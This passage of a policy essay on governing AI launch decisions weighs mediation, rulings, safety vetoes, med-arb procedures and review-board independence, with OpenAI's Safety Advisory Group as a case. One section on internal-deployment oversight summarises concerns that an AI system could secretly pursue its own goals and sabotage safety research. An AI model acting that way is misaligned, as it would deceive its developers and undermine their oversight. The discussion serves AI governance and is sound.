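Finally, both teams in the table weigh failures as well as lost sales, which real teams may not do. If safety staff care only about failures and the product team cares only about sales, mediation fails under either default. Safety staff will reject the limited release when the default is to wait, because waiting carries no risk of failure, and the product team will reject it when the default is to launch.

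### Splitting the difference

One argument for a ruling is that negotiation can't settle a question of fact, such as whether the model raises the pass rate by 25 points. Two teams may agree on a number and both be wrong.

Suppose the teams split the difference between 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The ordinary average is 1.05 per cent, which is above the break-even point, so the company should wait. But because the estimates differ by a factor of 20, someone used to thinking in ratios might prefer the geometric mean, the square root of their product. That is about 0.45 per cent, and at that figure a full launch is better than waiting. Both averages are fair to the two sides, so the launch decision would depend on a choice that has nothing to do with biology.

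This is a good argument against bargaining over the estimate, but the teams can compromise on what to do while still disagreeing about the danger. The limited release has the lowest expected loss of the three choices for any chance of failure between about 0.3 and 12 per cent. That range includes both averages, so a compromise on the launch can be worth a lot.

A ruling doesn't produce any new data either. The volunteer test is compatible with anything from −10 to +50 points, so a review body that declares the model below the threshold is guessing too. It would be more useful for the body to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If it rules that the extra safeguards apply unless testing excludes the danger, the product team has to find better evidence or accept the safeguards. The two teams could agree on the same rule themselves, but the side it disadvantages has little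 reason to.

### Bargaining power and the written policy

The table also illustrates how power can shape a mediated agreement. The side that loses less if the talks fail usually gets better terms. At an AI developer, that side is often the product team, since executives have already approved the launch date and lost sales are easier to count than avoided disasters. A mediated agreement may then mostly reflect which side had less to lose. Meta's product leaders, for example, had little reason to bargain over parental controls once they could cite Zuckerberg's decision.

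Lawyers have had a related argument about mediation in general. Mediators commonly use interest-based negotiation, which focuses on what each side needs rather than what it demands. *Three Ways of Looking at Dispute Resolution* (Mamo, 2020) describes the method as central to modern dispute-resolution theory, but critics have long complained that it weakens the protection of legal rights. If a tenant mainly needs somewhere to live, for example, a mediator can meet that need by finding her another flat, without establishing whether the landlord broke the law.

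Mediation can bargain away the commitments in a safety framework, much as it can bargain away legal rights. If a mediator asks the head of safety what he needs, he may ask for two more engineers and an earlier start next time, and the product team can easily agree. Meanwhile, the company has released a model without the reliable filter it promised the public, and nobody in the mediation had the authority to give up that promise.

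Two changes would answer much of this argument without giving the review body the power to rule. The company could make waiting the default, and the mediator could refuse to help with any agreement that breaches the framework. But a default of waiting gives the bargaining power to the safety staff, who may use it just as selfishly. If they aren't responsible for sales, they can hold out for the full three weeks even when the limited release would be nearly as safe. The company would then need someone with the power to overrule them, which the mediator doesn't have.

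The argument also relies on the assumption that the product team has less power over the body giving the ruling than over the safety staff. Whether this is true depends on who appoints the body's members.

### A decision that someone has to defend

An agreement between two teams may leave no one responsible for it. If the model later helps someone make a pathogen, the product lead can say that safety staff signed off, and the head of safety can say that he got the best terms available. People who want the body to decide argue that a named decision-maker who gives written reasons is easier to hold responsible.

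The American legal theorist Lon Fuller gives this argument its firmest basis in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He defined adjudication as a process in which an institution guarantees the people affected a chance to take part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. He concluded that the decision must itself be reasoned, because presenting arguments would be a farce if the judge could ignore them. Adjudication therefore carries "a burden of rationality not borne by any other form of social ordering".

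A contract needs no justification beyond its benefit to both parties. In Fuller's example, a farmer with too many potatoes who trades some for another farmer's onions can defend the trade by saying that it was good for them both. But the teams in the launch dispute are bargaining over other people's safety, so their own satisfaction with a deal would be a poor justification to someone the model has harmed.

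A formal hearing also helps dissenters. The Cato Institute's *Litigation Bargaining Regulation* defends adversary processes, in which opposing sides argue their cases, partly because they give dissent and criticism a systematic channel. Such a process entitles a junior evaluator with a worrying test result to a hearing, whereas in a negotiation she depends on her manager to raise the result.

A body that only advises can hold the same hearing and record the same reasons as one that decides. If seven members decide by majority vote, each can shift responsibility to the others almost as easily as two disputing teams can shift it to each other. Accountability requires someone to take responsibility for the decision and explain it, and that person could be the chief executive, acting on the body's advice.

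### Disputes with many connected parts

Much of what the two teams know never reaches the review body. In a dispute over a model's filter, for example, the engineers know which repair they trust least, and the product lead knows which customers would accept a model without biology answers. Supporters of mediation argue that the teams can use this knowledge to design a settlement that the body would not think of. If safety staff ask for a three-week delay and the product team wants to launch on Tuesday, a body that can only choose between those requests cannot propose a limited release to the customers who would accept one.

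A body with wider powers could impose the limited release itself, so this is partly an objection to a badly designed ruling. And although the teams know the model and its customers best, that gives them no special insight into how much risk strangers should bear. But a body that designs its own terms has a problem Fuller described.

Fuller asked which tasks don't suit adjudication. His test was whether the parties' evidence and arguments would still mean anything if a judge had the task. One example was the will of a Mrs Timken, who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without dividing them up. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so a decision about any one picture changes the right decision about all the others. The museums' lawyers would have no clear question to argue about. Fuller called such tasks polycentric, or many-centred,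 and compared them to a spider's web. Pulling one strand spreads tension through the whole web, and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension, not just twice as much.

A launch has some of this structure. Switching off biology answers makes the new model's filter matter less, but students with harmless questions may go back to the older model, which has a worse filter. A faster volunteer test may take engineers away from repairing the filter. A six-week delay might have different effects from a three-week delay, because it could run into the training of the next model and affect a team that had no part in the dispute. Fuller thought this last kind of effect especially important. Because each possible ruling would have its own consequences, who is entitled to a hearing could depend on the ruling itself.

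Fuller thought that only managerial direction and contract suited problems that are polycentric enough. At an AI developer, the chief executive can give an order or the teams can make a deal. For the detailed terms of a release, his argument therefore favours a body that mediates or advises.

But Fuller called this a matter of degree, since nearly every case that reaches a judge has some hidden connections. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during the work might kill more people than the underpasses would save. Courts decide such cases anyway, and Fuller thought they could handle them if they treated earlier rulings flexibly and revised them as new problems came up.

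His test gives different answers for the five disagreements in the invented dispute. Two are good candidates for a ruling because they are narrow: whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is a numerical question both sides can address with evidence, and what "shows" means, which they can argue from the text. Whether the filter is adequate suits a ruling only if the company chose a measure in advance, because otherwise the two sides have no common standard to argue about. Time and resources suit bargaining. Residual risk suits neither method very well, because the framework contains no principle for deciding how much danger is acceptable, and two teams can't consent for the public by making a deal. That leaves managerial direction, meaning a decision by the chief executive, unless someone outside the company sets the limit.

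The railway case is a warning about the ruling on "shows". If the body holds that the safeguards apply only after a test has proved danger, the product team will cite the ruling next year for a much more capable model. The ruling would be easier to revise if it explained why the doubt was tolerable for this model with this filter.

In practice, the roles can blur without anyone planning it. Fuller expected that a judge faced with Mrs Timken's paintings would be tempted to mediate. His *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* describes a controversy, almost as old as labour arbitration, over the proper role of labour arbitrators, who settle disputes between employers and unions.

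### Who controls the decision?

Who has the right to decide may matter less than who understands the question. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this difference mathematically. They called the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over what happens real authority. In their model, a superior holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes projects. At an AI developer, the superior could be the chief executive, the subordinate an advisory review body, and the projects the possible terms of a release.

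At the start neither knows which terms are good. Both investigate, at a cost that rises more and more steeply with effort. The chief executive finds out with probability *p* and the review body with probability *q*. There are three possible results:

- If the chief executive finds out, she chooses the terms she likes best, which are worth *B* to her.
- If only the body finds out, it recommends the terms it likes best. She approves them, because choosing blindly could be much worse.
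- If neither finds out, nothing happens.

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent and *q* is 80 per cent. The chief executive decides from her own knowledge in 30 per cent of cases. She approves the body's recommendation in another 56 per cent (80 per cent of the remaining 70). Although she signs every decision, the body has real authority over more of them.

How much each side gains depends on how similar their goals are. The body's favourite terms are worth *αB* to the chief executive on average, where *α* is 1 if the two want the same thing and close to 0 if they want very different things. In the same way, her favourite terms are worth *βb* to the body, which would get *b* from its own. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the expected results are:

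- for the chief executive, *pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*
- for the review body, *pβb* + (1 − *p*)*qb*

The body benefits from its effort only when the chief executive hasn't found out for herself. An increase in *q* is therefore worth (1 − *p*)*b* to it. If she investigates so thoroughly that *p* is 80 per cent, the increase is worth only 0.2*b*, and the body's members may reasonably see little reason to spend a weekend on the test results.

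If the chief executive gives the body formal authority, it gets its preferred terms whenever it finds out. Extra effort is then worth (1 − *βp*)*b*. With *β* at 0.5 and *p* still at 80 per cent, that is 0.6*b*, three times as much as before. The chief executive now has less reason to investigate, so *p* falls and the body's incentive grows further. She gets a better-informed review body but loses control and knows less about what it is doing.

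This is a reason to let the body decide, but the same model provides the best argument against it, which is that staff may hide problems from someone who can rule against them. In this case, the review body is the superior with the right to decide, and the product team is the subordinate. The team already knows something that would make the body's investigation easier, such as which kinds of question get past the filter most often, and must choose whether to share it.

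In the model, the team gains from sharing only if *β* is greater than *q*. Here *β* is the share of its best result that the team would get from the body's preferred terms, and *q* is the team's own chance of finding the terms that suit it. A product team that knows its AI model well might have a *q* of 0.9, and if it expects the body to be strict, *β* might be 0.3. That team does better by keeping quiet and hoping the body approves its proposal. If the team made the final decision and the body could only advise, sharing would do no harm, because the team could ignore advice it disliked. Aghion and Tirole doubt that sharing would be harmless in every richer version of the model. They also find that when goals are close enough, a subordinate may share more than an independent team would.

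The argument is weaker than it seems, because it relies on a model in which nobody can require the team to share what it knows. A developer can require a report on what testers found and punish anyone who falsifies it. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with one of monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking improves behaviour. Deleting a failed test result is misconduct of this kind. Their model better describes an engineer who has a hunch about a third hole in the filter and no duty to mention it. Engineers could keep such hunches from a body with the power to rule.

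Limiting a body to advice also probably wouldn't be enough to make staff speak freely. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the panels that hear dissent can't decide anything, and many employees are still afraid to use them.

Urgency further weakens the superior's formal authority. In a version of the model where she can start investigating only after receiving a proposal, she checks less when a delay would use up more of the product's useful life. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate with a self-serving proposal might therefore submit it late, although a suspicious superior could treat lateness as a warning. With five days left, the chief executive in the invented dispute may approve whatever she receives in a usable form. She needs the reports much earlier if she is to judge the matter for herself.

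### The executive who bears the responsibility

Defenders of an advisory body usually argue that the chief executive should make the final decision because she answers for the whole company. She can weigh a launch against other commitments, which a review body that considers only the danger can't do. If the launch goes wrong, directors can dismiss her and customers can sue the company.

Aghion and Tirole offer some support for this. They find that a superior should keep decisions that matter a great deal to her and those where she can't trust the subordinate's preferences. A major launch matters to a chief executive. But they also find that she has more to gain by delegating when the problem is new and she has little experience of it, which is often true of a dangerous capability. They mention a legal view that a superior who can intervene should be liable when the subordinate couldn't pay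 for the damage. Seven employees on a review body couldn't pay $10 billion, so the responsibility has to stay with the company whatever powers the body has.

The model measures success by what the superior gets. It can explain why chief executives keep launch decisions for themselves, but it leaves out the strangers a launch might harm. An executive who bears a tenth of the harm is responsible for the decision only in a limited sense. The hypothetical chief executive may also have approved the launch date, in which case she would be deciding whether she had been wrong. The model also has only one subordinate, whereas a real chief executive hears from the product team too and may be less ready to approve the review body's proposal than the superior in the model.

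One of Aghion and Tirole's variations suggests a middle course, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without prior approval. The superior can reverse the decision later, but this is difficult enough that she does it only when she would otherwise lose a lot. An AI developer could let its review body's ruling stand unless the chief executive overrode it and explained herself in writing to the directors. She would still decide the disputes that mattered most to her, which might not be the ones that mattered most to everyone else.

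### Should safety leads have a veto?

Soon after OpenAI published the first version of its framework, writers on AI safety argued about whether the company's safety staff should be able to stop a launch. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that the structure had no veto points. It treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, so anyone who could overrule one could also overrule the other. He noted that, in theory, if one person decides and another has the right to overrule them, the second person is really making the decisions.

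In a January forum post, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash (2024) proposed that the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the head of its Preparedness team, which did the technical work, should each be able to veto the development or deployment of a model. He thought that if the chief executive believed a model was safe but one of these two believed it had an unacceptably high chance of causing a catastrophe, the disagreement itself was a good reason not to proceed.

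His reasoning depends on how often the safety leads are right. Suppose that each of the two recognises four out of five dangerous models and wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either can veto a launch, together they stop 96 per cent of the dangerous models and 19 per cent of the safe ones. That trade-off is worthwhile when a launch could cause a catastrophe, but not for a routine update. Their mistakes would probably be related, since both would read the same test results, so the second veto would add less.

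A reader replied under Akash's post that the case for giving the head of safety a veto was less obvious than it seemed, because a company that has to grant one may appoint somebody more agreeable. The reader would rather have someone who notices problems and has to persuade others than someone with a veto who notices none.

Whether a veto helps depends on how much it changes who is appointed. An adviser without a veto who notices 80 per cent of dangerous models and persuades the chief executive half the time would stop 40 per cent of them. If an appointee with a veto blocks every dangerous model she notices, she does better than the adviser only if she notices more than 40 per cent. No public evidence shows how much a veto would change appointments at an AI developer. It seems likely to change them if the chief executive makes the appointment, and to change them less if someone else does.

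A veto might also make its holder more careful. Aghion and Tirole suggest that when people with different goals share authority, each may have more reason to investigate instead of relying on the others' recommendations. They add that these conflicting goals can make a veto more likely. So the agreeable appointee might at least read the reports, because her name would be on the decision.

### A board for internal deployment

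The proposals so far concern a review body of employees. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) go further for one type of decision. They want an independent board to decide whether a developer may use its most advanced systems internally.

They worry mainly about two dangers. A system that secretly pursues its own goals could sabotage AI research, including safety research, if the company used it for that work. A company could also gain enormous economic or political power from systems that outsiders didn't know it had. In both cases the people at risk are mostly outside the company, and the company has a strong incentive to move quickly, because AI that speeds up AI research could put it further ahead of its rivals. The case for leaving the decision to the chief executive is weakest under these conditions.

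Under the proposal, a team of employees would test a system before anyone in the company used it, apply technical restrictions and write a report. The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report, consult outside experts if it was unsure, and make the final decision. If it allowed the system, it would also write the policy on who could use it and for what. Stix and colleagues suggest filling the board with independent experts appointed by the company or, once the systems become a matter of national security, with government officials. They expect the independent experts to have fewer conflicts of interest than employees.

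Aghion and Tirole's model suggests a weakness in this arrangement. A board that knows only what is in the staff report has formal authority, but the report's writers may have most of the real authority. Stix and colleagues partly address this by giving the board its own sources of information, such as records of how staff use the system, regular audits of who has access, and the right to request outside assessments. In the model, such sources make the board more likely to find things out for itself. They may also discourage the testing team from volunteering what it only suspects, although Stix and colleagues also want clear channels for reporting concerns.

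Fuller's distinction applies here too. Whether a system may go into internal use is a fairly narrow question, especially if the company has set thresholds in advance, as Stix and colleagues recommend. Deciding which teams may use it, for which tasks and with how much supervision is closer to dividing up Mrs Timken's paintings. The board would act as a manager for that part of its work and would probably need to negotiate with the research teams.

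Stix and colleagues qualify their proposal in a footnote, warning that an external board isn't an infallible solution because much depends on "others' authority to disband them or overrule their decisions". Their example is OpenAI's board of directors, which used its formal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. A company that appoints experts to oversee internal deployment could probably dismiss them more easily than OpenAI could replace its directors.

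## Can one body mediate first and decide later?

Bargaining suits some parts of the hypothetical launch dispute and a ruling suits others, so the company may want its review body to seek an agreement first and then decide whatever remains. Businesses have long used procedures like this for contract disputes, combining mediation with arbitration, in which both sides agree to be bound by a private arbitrator's decision.

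In the usual version, med-arb, one person mediates and, if the talks fail, decides the case as arbitrator. Stipanowich (2021), in *Arbitration, Mediation, and Mixed Modes*, gives the main reasons for using the same person. Nobody has to explain the case twice, the dispute is certain to end, and the prospect of a ruling, which practitioners call the "big stick", may push the two sides to settle.

Arb-med reverses the order. Lu (2022) describes the process in *Med-Arb and Arb-Med*. The arbitrator hears the case, writes a decision and seals it in an envelope. The two sides then try mediation without knowing the decision, and open the envelope only if they fail to agree. In the launch dispute, the review body would hold its hearing on Friday, seal its ruling, and spend the weekend helping the teams settle.

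### Why would anyone hold the hearing first?

Lu uses a standard model of settlement to explain the appeal of arb-med, which looks wasteful because the two sides pay for a full hearing they may not need. Two parties, A and B, dispute $100. A puts its chance of winning at *a*, and B puts its own at *b*. Both dislike risk, which the model represents by valuing any sum at its square root, so a certain $25 is worth as much to them as a 50% chance of $100. Arbitration costs each of them *c*, measured on the same square-root scale. A settlement gives *S* dollars to A and the rest to B.

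Each side accepts a settlement if it is worth at least as much as going to arbitration. Both will therefore accept any *S* in this range:

(10*a* − *c*)² ≤ *S* ≤ 100 − (10*b* − *c*)²

Suppose both are overconfident, with *a* at 80 per cent and *b* at 70 per cent, and *c* is 1. If they mediate first, A needs at least $49 and B will pay up to $64, so they can settle. If they mediate after the hearing, they have already paid for it and *c* drops out of the calculation. A now needs at least $64 and B will pay no more than $51, so they cannot settle.

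But each side also learns at a hearing how strong the other's case is. If this brought *a* down to 60 per cent and *b* to 50, any figure from $36 to $75 would suit both. The better order depends on whether the two sides would gain more by avoiding the hearing or by learning from it.

At an AI developer, the main drawback of a hearing would be the time it takes. The launch teams might learn a lot from one, but with five days left, it could leave them too little time to bargain.

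### Talking to the person who may judge you

The main objection to med-arb is that people speak less freely to a mediator who may later rule against them. An engineer might privately tell a mediator which repair to the filter she trusts least. The head of safety might admit that he could accept a release without biology answers. A mediator needs to hear such things to find a deal, but neither the engineer nor the head of safety would want the person deciding the dispute to know them.

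Stipanowich quotes an American lawyer who had 13 sessions with a mediator who would later make findings of fact for a court. The lawyer said both sides were "putting on a performance of sorts" to shape the mediator's view. Lon Fuller criticised combining the two roles as early as 1962.

The judge may also rely on something that one side said in confidence and the other had no chance to answer. In a case that a correspondent described to Stipanowich, a building subcontractor with a claim against a general contractor was planning a merger. The mediator's private comments sounded so favourable that the subcontractor let him arbitrate, and the merging companies entered the expected award on their balance sheet. He ruled for the general contractor, partly because of information that the contractor had given him privately and nobody had raised at the hearing. The merger failed and the subcontractor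 went bankrupt. This is one person's account, but it shows that a mediator's remarks can also mislead people who take them as a preview of the ruling.

Even an honest arbitrator may be unable to ignore what he heard as a mediator. Lu points to research in which trained professionals such as judges couldn't disregard information they were supposed to ignore. In one experiment, researchers asked sitting American judges to set damages for the pain and suffering of a man who had lost an arm. Some read that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, along with a reminder that such talks were not admissible as evidence. They awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from judges who saw no figure. In a separate comparison, a demand of $175,000 lowered the average award from $1.4 million to $612,000. The median awards moved in the same directions but by less, from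 $700,000 to $1 million and from $600,000 to $500,000.

A review body could make the same mistake. If its chair hears in private that the product team would accept a ten-day delay, the chair may start to see ten days as the natural ruling, regardless of the test results.

Sealing the decision before mediation protects it from anything said in the talks, but creates other problems. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Med + Arb*, a party may give up on the talks because it thinks the mediator has already taken a side. The mediator may steer the parties towards the sealed ruling, perhaps without meaning to. If the mediator learns something in the talks that makes the ruling look wrong, he may press for a settlement so that it stays sealed.

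Most of these problems disappear if different people mediate and decide, provided the mediator doesn't reveal what each side said in confidence. Lu reports that the International Chamber of Commerce, which runs a major arbitration court, strongly discourages using the same person for both roles. Separating the roles does mean that a second group has to learn the case.

It also matters that businesses can choose or refuse these procedures. Stipanowich describes an arbitrator in a dispute worth hundreds of millions of dollars who kept asking the parties to let him mediate. One side worried that he would punish it in the ruling for refusing. Employees would have even more reason to worry if the chair of a review body suggested an informal chat.

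### Does the prospect of a ruling help people agree?

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, tested this at a community mediation centre. They randomly assigned disputants and mediators to one of three arrangements for when talks failed: the hearing ended without a decision, the mediator decided the case, or someone who had not attended decided it.

People whose mediator might later rule on the dispute did more joint problem-solving and were less hostile and competitive than people in ordinary mediation. Those whose dispute would go to a different person for a ruling came in between. This supports the "big stick" argument, but people have a reason to behave well in front of someone who may judge them, and they can do so without being candid. The experiment also found that mediators were less involved throughout the session when they knew somebody else would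 decide, which is a weakness of separating the roles.

The prospect of a ruling can also discourage agreement. Kritikos's *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* reports a series of laboratory experiments in which people bargained over how to divide a sum. About 10 per cent of negotiations failed when failure left both sides with nothing, compared with one in three when an arbitrator would step in and choose any division he liked. Under final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must pick one side's last offer, failures rose only slightly, and equal splits roughly doubled to 80 per cent.

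The two results are compatible. Kritikos's bargainers had no mediator, and with an arbitrator they lost much less by failing to agree. Similarly, a team in the launch dispute that expects to win the ruling would have little reason to compromise the day before.

*Putting the Cart Before the Horse* (2002) describes an experiment comparing mediation followed by arbitration (med-arb) with the reverse order (arb-med), for both individuals and teams. Disputants who had arbitration first settled more often in mediation, and their settlements had a higher joint benefit. These results are consistent with an earlier theoretical article by Ross and Conlon. But a settlement that is better for both sides can still be bad for people who aren't part of the dispute, and they matter most in a dispute over a launch.

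Evidence from workplaces is also encouraging. In *An experiment in the mediation of grievances*, Goldberg and Brett describe a trial in American coal mines that tested whether mediation could replace some expensive arbitration. Mediation resolved nearly 90 per cent of the grievances. Mine managers and union officials have to keep working together, as product and safety teams do, though a miner's grievance seldom puts outsiders at risk. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* concludes from controlled tests that adding a non-binding stage before a binding one can give the best results on cost and acceptability in wage, contract and grievance disputes.

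There is less direct evidence about candour. In a 2014 survey reported by Stipanowich, 50 of 74 experienced mediators who had played both roles called the experience generally satisfactory, 13 had mixed experiences and 11 were generally dissatisfied. Several of the dissatisfied mediators mentioned guarded parties or the use of information given in confidence. Lu describes some practitioners who say that parties rarely withhold information strategically, but mediators can't easily know what people didn't tell them.

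Overall, the evidence favours trying to reach an agreement before issuing a ruling, and the experiment with judges is a good reason to have different people mediate and decide. A single review body could supply both people, but colleagues may discuss the case with each other, so an outside mediator would be safer.

### The ombudsman, who never decides

Some organisations also employ an ombudsman (or "ombuds") whom staff can consult in confidence. *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* describes the ombudsman as a senior manager whom the employer designates as independent and neutral, and who reports to the highest possible level. Public ombudsmen often investigate complaints against governments, but organisational ombudsmen don't. Under the International Ombuds Association's *2022 IOA Ombuds Charter*, a model for employers, the ombudsman talks to people off the record and may offer informal mediation,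 but has no authority to investigate, adjudicate, or make or override decisions.

These limits on the ombudsman's role help to protect confidentiality. Rowe and MacAllister (2025) argue that the role depends on independence, impartiality, confidentiality and informality, and that each supports the others. An ombudsman who issued rulings would need to keep evidence and show it to both sides, so staff would have less reason to confide in him.

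In the invented company, a junior evaluator who thinks her manager is playing down a test result could confidentially ask the ombudsman how to raise the issue. That conversation wouldn't start a formal process or delay the launch, so she would still have to raise the issue herself or give someone else permission to.

The promise of confidentiality also depends on the law that backs it. The International Ombuds Association's standards treat people who use the service as having agreed not to call the ombudsman to testify, but an outside party such as a state attorney general has not agreed to this. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to adopt a model law on organisational ombudsmen.

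The charter bars the ombudsman from taking part in any formal process, and consulting him is voluntary. If the company makes mediation a compulsory step before a ruling on the launch dispute, someone else should lead it.

### The launch dispute in two stages

The procedure below is a hypothetical example. It combines parts that other fields have used separately, and nobody has tested the combination. It begins on Thursday, five days before the launch, and the release is on hold until it ends.

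| When | What happens | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The teams write a joint statement of agreed and disputed facts. The company names a mediator and a panel of three. | Each team submits its own version. |
| Friday | The mediator leads a four-hour meeting. | The dispute goes to the panel. |
| Saturday to noon on Monday | The panel hears both teams and writes a ruling. | The launch waits up to two more days, then the chief executive decides. |
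| Monday afternoon | The chief executive may override the ruling, with written reasons. | The ruling stands. |

The joint statement comes from NASA's formal dissent process. It would record that the teams agree on the volunteers' results and on the two holes that engineers had repaired, but disagree on whether the threshold applies, whether a third hole is likely and how much risk is acceptable. A team that wants delay could haggle over the wording, so if the teams haven't agreed by the end of the day, each may submit its own version. The two heads might also agree on an account that leaves out a junior engineer's doubts, so anyone who worked on the tests should be able to attach a note.

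Friday's meeting is modeled on mediation and hospital ethics consultation, and it resembles the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "rapid resolution." The mediator doesn't belong to the review body and tells the panel only whether the teams agreed and on what terms. The teams would discuss mostly time and resources, and might agree to a release without biology answers. The panel would then check only that the agreement complied with the safety framework.

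The meeting could fail if one team is confident it will win on Monday. A team could also make offers just to find out what the other would accept. Final-offer arbitration might discourage extreme positions, but it would be a poor way to decide how safe a model must be. Equal splits, as in Kritikos's experiments, are a sensible way to divide money, but a filter halfway between an adequate one and an inadequate one may still be inadequate.

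If the meeting doesn't resolve the dispute, three members of the review body decide it. None of them works for either team or attended the meeting. This separation is borrowed from commercial arbitration that uses different people at each stage. The panel resembles one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though the commission's panel only advises. The review body's panel might rule that the extra safeguards apply because the volunteer test hasn't excluded the danger, and that the current filter doesn't yet meet the standard. The model could then launch on Tuesday only if it didn't answer biology questions.

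The panel could easily go wrong. The company may employ only a few people who understand the volunteer test, and most may already be involved in the dispute. Someone may also mention Friday's offers over lunch. The panel could ask an outside biologist for help, but five days leaves little time to find one.

The override resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which a decision stands unless a superior reverses it. The duty to explain an override comes from NASA's rules. Only the chief executive may override a ruling, so the product lead can't appeal to a more sympathetic vice-president. If the chief executive accepts the ruling, she still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the product team expects her to override an unfavourable ruling, the team has no reason to bargain on Friday.

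### Delay and emergencies

Either team could exploit the timetable. Safety staff could raise a new objection every time a ruling went against them, and the product team could hand over its test results the night before a launch. To discourage this, the company could start the timetable only when the reports are complete, and reopen a case only for new evidence. It also names the panel on Thursday, before the mediation, so that talks can't postpone the decision. Two dispute-resolution centres in Singapore similarly open an arbitration formally before the parties mediate, and Lu credits their procedure with deterring strategic delay. But some late objections are legitimate. If an engineer finds a third hole in the filter on Monday afternoon, the launch should wait while the panel looks at the new evidence.

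Some disputes can't wait even a day. If a model already running inside the company starts attacking outside systems, an employee on duty should be able to stop it immediately, before the procedure begins. If people are already misusing a model, waiting for a panel to approve an urgent repair would prolong the harm, so the chief executive could approve it immediately and have the panel review the decision within a few days. This exception should cover only the repair, not any new features that come with it, because product teams would otherwise soon learn to call ordinary launches urgent.

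## What makes a review body independent?

A member of a review body who belongs to neither team in a dispute may still depend on the chief executive for her job, bonus and promotions. The panel in the two-stage procedure has this weakness because all three of its members are employees, and the person who can override their rulings can also influence their pay.

Almost any company can call its review body independent, but the claim is hard to test until someone breaks it into parts. The table lists eight parts that an outsider could check if the company answered honestly, and gives the answers for the invented company's review body.

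| What to check | In the invented company |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members | The chief executive, at any time |
| How long they serve | One year, renewable |
| Who sets their pay and promotion | Their usual managers |
| What shares they own | About $4 million each |
| Whom the body reports to | The chief executive |
| Who controls its budget | The chief executive, who approves each outside expert |
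| What it can see | Reports from the two teams, without the underlying test results |
| Whether it can open a case unasked | No |

Some of these features matter mainly in combination. With a one-year term, who decides on renewal matters more than the term's length. If the chief executive decides and all seven seats come up every year, she can replace a majority within 12 months of a ruling she dislikes. If only one seat came up each year and she couldn't remove anyone early, she would need four years. Short terms do less harm when members choose their own successors, although they may keep choosing people who think like them.

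Owning shares can give a board member a reason to vote for either delay or launch, depending on how much of the harm from a failure the company would have to pay for. Suppose the company is worth $300 billion. The three-week delay costs $90 million, which takes $1,200 off a member's $4 million holding. If the company pays for all the harm, a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion failure takes off about $2,700 on average. A member who accepted the safety staff's estimate and cared only about her shares would therefore vote to wait. If the company had to pay for only a tenth of the harm, her expected loss from a failure would fall to about $270 and she would vote to launch.

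Neither sum would sway someone with $4 million in shares, but a fall in the share price could. If news of the delay convinced investors that the company was falling behind and the shares fell by 5 per cent, she would lose $200,000. She might also forfeit shares she hadn't yet received if the company dismissed her.

A review body that can't open its own cases has to rely on other people to notice a danger and refer it. With the power to start an inquiry itself, a body that heard about the two OpenAI employees' emails about monitoring could have taken them up without an executive's permission.

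### Two outside boards that failed

Independence is only part of the design. A company that sets up an ethics board has five choices to make:

- what the board is responsible for, which could be advice on strategy, reviews of each release, interpretation of the company's principles or even the election of directors
- whether it is part of the company or a separate legal entity
- who sits on it
- how it makes decisions, and whether they bind the company
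- what money, staff and information it gets

A review body that is a separate entity can hold the company to a contract, and its members care less about rewards inside the company. It could also serve several developers and learn from all of them. But a good choice about one part of a board's design doesn't make up for a bad choice about another, as Google and Axon both found.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council about a week later, before it had done any work. All its members came from outside Google, which gave it distance from management, but Google had chosen them without winning the trust of the staff whose work they would discuss. A better appointment process might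 have helped, though any council with a wide enough range of views to be useful will probably include somebody whom many employees dislike.

Most members of Axon's board resigned over the drone plan after the board had existed for three years, long enough for them to learn about the company's products. The company then paused the project, and the resignations seem to have persuaded it to do so when the board's advice could not. But members can resign only once, and the board lost the people most likely to object to the next product.

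### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does badly on most of the list. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members and chair, decides whether to reappoint them after a year, and provides the resources for their work. The same person makes the launch decision on which the group advises. The chair decides for the group when members disagree, so leadership can shape the group's advice through its choice of chair.

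The framework sets no special rules on members' pay or shares. The members are company leaders from different departments, so they presumably report to ordinary managers and own shares, as their colleagues do.

When OpenAI published the framework, the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The framework did not name the other members, and outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest if they don't know who is in the group. A spokesperson said one-year terms would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, which is a reasonable aim because people who review the same kind of report for years can get used to its gaps.

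The group does better on access to information. Besides the two reports on each covered launch, it reviews "all other relevant materials" and can ask for an independent expert's opinion. It can also request a deep dive on a model whose automated test results suggest it is near the Critical threshold. This is close to a power to open a case, but the group needs the test results first. The framework gives it no general right to investigate something nobody has reported, such as poor monitoring during training.

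### OpenAI's committee of directors

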